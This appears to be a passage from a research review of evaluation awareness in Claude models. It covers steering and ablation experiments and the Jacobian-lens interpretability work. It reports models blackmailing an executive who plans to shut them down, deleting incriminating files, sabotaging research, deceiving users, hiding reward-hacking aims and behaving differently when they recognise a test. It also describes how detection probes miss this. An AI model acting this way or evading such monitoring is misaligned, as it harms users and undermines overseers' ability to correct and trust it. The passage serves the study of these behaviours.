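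Even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research-sabotage prompts. Anthropic concludes that awareness explains part of the improvement between the two models. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

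The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because the scenarios are unusually tempting and the researchers tuned the steering for a large effect.

### Whether the model normally relies on these directions

As with Walrus, steering along a direction can change the output even if that direction does not normally determine it. Anthropic checked this by generating ten responses to each honeypot without steering. It used the early version of the model because the final one mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four original features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

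The weak correlation is weak evidence that the model normally relies on these features. But we would also expect a weak correlation if the features were active on almost every honeypot, because they would then vary too little to correlate strongly with behaviour. An interchange with a similar task from real use would be a stronger test.

### Damage, suspicion and caution

The steering might have damaged the model's ability to reason about a situation. The control with random features makes this less likely, and the researchers excluded garbled responses. But they scaled the random features to match the chosen SAE features, not the four directions from paired texts, so the control is weaker for those four. In one example, the model was steered with one of these directions and deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion. This lack of discussion is unusual for its misaligned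 responses, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

Alternatively, the directions may contain suspicion or caution as well as awareness. Suppose $t$ is 1 when the model recognises a test, and $s$ is 1 when it suspects wrongdoing. It mentions a test only if $t$ is above 0.5, and misbehaves only if $s$ is below 0.5. In a honeypot, both are 1. Subtracting the direction $(t, s) = (1, 0.6)$ leaves $t=0$ and $s=0.4$. The model stops mentioning the test and starts misbehaving, although whether it misbehaves never depended on $t$.

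Anthropic considers a version of this explanation unlikely because the paired texts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to encode ethics. This argument is weaker for suspicion than for ethics, because the "fake or suspicious content" feature also makes the word "fraud" more likely, and suspicion of fraud would help a model behave well in real use too. Other features that became more active on the honeypots concerned cautious refusals and attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions. Suppressing these features would show how much misbehaviour comes from a loss of caution alone.

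It is also unclear whether internally recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, or whether only writing it down does. In the file-deletion example, the unsteered response did not mention a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness can affect behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave.

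Tim Hua and his colleagues tried suppressing evaluation awareness in a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they knew how it behaved outside tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, changing the model's activations made it behave in a test as it did with real users. This shows that the method can work, but not that it reproduces a model's behaviour with real users when that behaviour is unknown.

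### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on several models in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, and limited effects on other tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's suggestion that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also ask this in real use, and suppressing the question would make it look worse than it is. Mowshowitz thinks the suggestion should be fairly easy to test.

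He also notes that steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but, by some measures, barely changed its unspoken awareness of being tested. So where behaviour stayed the same under steering, the model may not have relied on that awareness, or the steering may not have removed it.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. Suppression increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

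Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness has had "only modest behavioral effects", which comes close to a deployment gap. The clearest case of no effect is the financial-crimes test on Sonnet 4.5. The "fake or suspicious content" feature had become more active in that test too, and suppression sometimes reduced mentions of tests, but the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero. This doesn't show that awareness played no part, because the model may have had other sufficient reasons to refuse.

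METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It nevertheless recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

Independent work has focused more on detecting awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) tests directions for it on a new dataset and plots how far each layer's AUROC is from 0.5. This plot treats scores of 0.2 and 0.8 as equally strong, although at 0.2 the direction usually gives real use a higher test-likeness score than tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Devbunova's warning that probes may respond to a prompt's format.

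### What a model can report and reason with

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues asked which internal representations Claude models can put into words and use in reasoning. They introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

For layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ changes the final layer's activations, at the same position and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

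$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Apart from a normalisation step, each word's score under the lens is its entry in $W_U J_\ell h_\ell$, where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final-layer activations into word scores. The logit lens, used in the study of clinical hazards, leaves out $J_\ell$. Only about 25 of the word directions are noticeably active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that these directions make up the J-space component, and it accounts for at most 10% of the activations' variance.

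The directions are derived from effects on the model's output, so they should predict what the model will say. The experiments on unspoken steps are more informative. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" component for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

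Gurnee and colleagues also built probes for the unspoken step without using the lens, and split each probe into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the step's J-space component at its original value, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%. So most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

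They found a larger contrast when the model had to name something it was thinking of. Swapping the J-space component of a concept put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. They scaled both changes to the same size. A component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so the scaling made it roughly four times as strong relative to the remainder as it normally is. The result shows that the model's reports are much more sensitive to changes in the J-space component than to equally large changes in the remainder, but it doesn't measure how much each part normally contributes.

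Other tasks bypass the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations at the words of the question.

| Task | Response after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Changes from Spanish to French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Still in Spanish |
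| Say whether the language changes partway through | Still correct |

"Spanish" was about equally readable in all four tasks, but the model relied on that representation only in the first two. The pattern was similar across eight passages. Continuing in Spanish requires some information about the language, which the model could still get from the passage, where the activations were unchanged.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped numbers at every position while the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. The swap did not change where the model broke lines, but the lens had shown no numbers during this task, so there was little to replace. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the information for both tasks, but it seems to bring a count into the J-space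 only when it has to report the count or reason with it.

Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, was similarly selective. It barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero at the strongest setting.

### Awareness and other states in the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then returned to evaluation awareness, using a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 finds emails that it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. They ablated 28 directions for words and word fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark". The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 responses, or about 7%. In the other 167, the model did not attempt blackmail, often because it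 considered blackmail wrong whatever its situation.

This repeats the 2025 result with a different method, but suspicion is again a possible explanation. In other transcripts, "fake" appeared in the lens when Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that someone had planted false search results, and when Opus 4.6 inserted a made-up bug into a program. The ablated directions therefore represent more than tests. The main comparison is also with the unaltered model, so it doesn't show what ablating 28 other active directions would have done.

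The researchers also used the lens as a detector for Opus 4.6, with a score built from two words, "fictional" and "simulation". Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets of tests, eight of them significantly. But only 12 of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than real programming sessions, so the score doesn't cleanly separate tests from real use.

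Other researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in its training rewards and hide this aim. In that model, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated prompts, but they never appeared in a comparison model without that training. The words are therefore useful to an auditor, but their absence doesn't show that a model is aligned. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does.

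Their last experiment tested reliance with a better control. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task and asked to do so. They then tested it, without interruptions, on situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score, from 0 to 1, was 0.25 before the training and 0.07 after it. Ablating 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. This shrank the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, which is good evidence that most of the improvement relied on those directions.

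In a second set of tests, which gave the model hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. A similar ablation raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the original model's to 0.48. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on the ablated directions.
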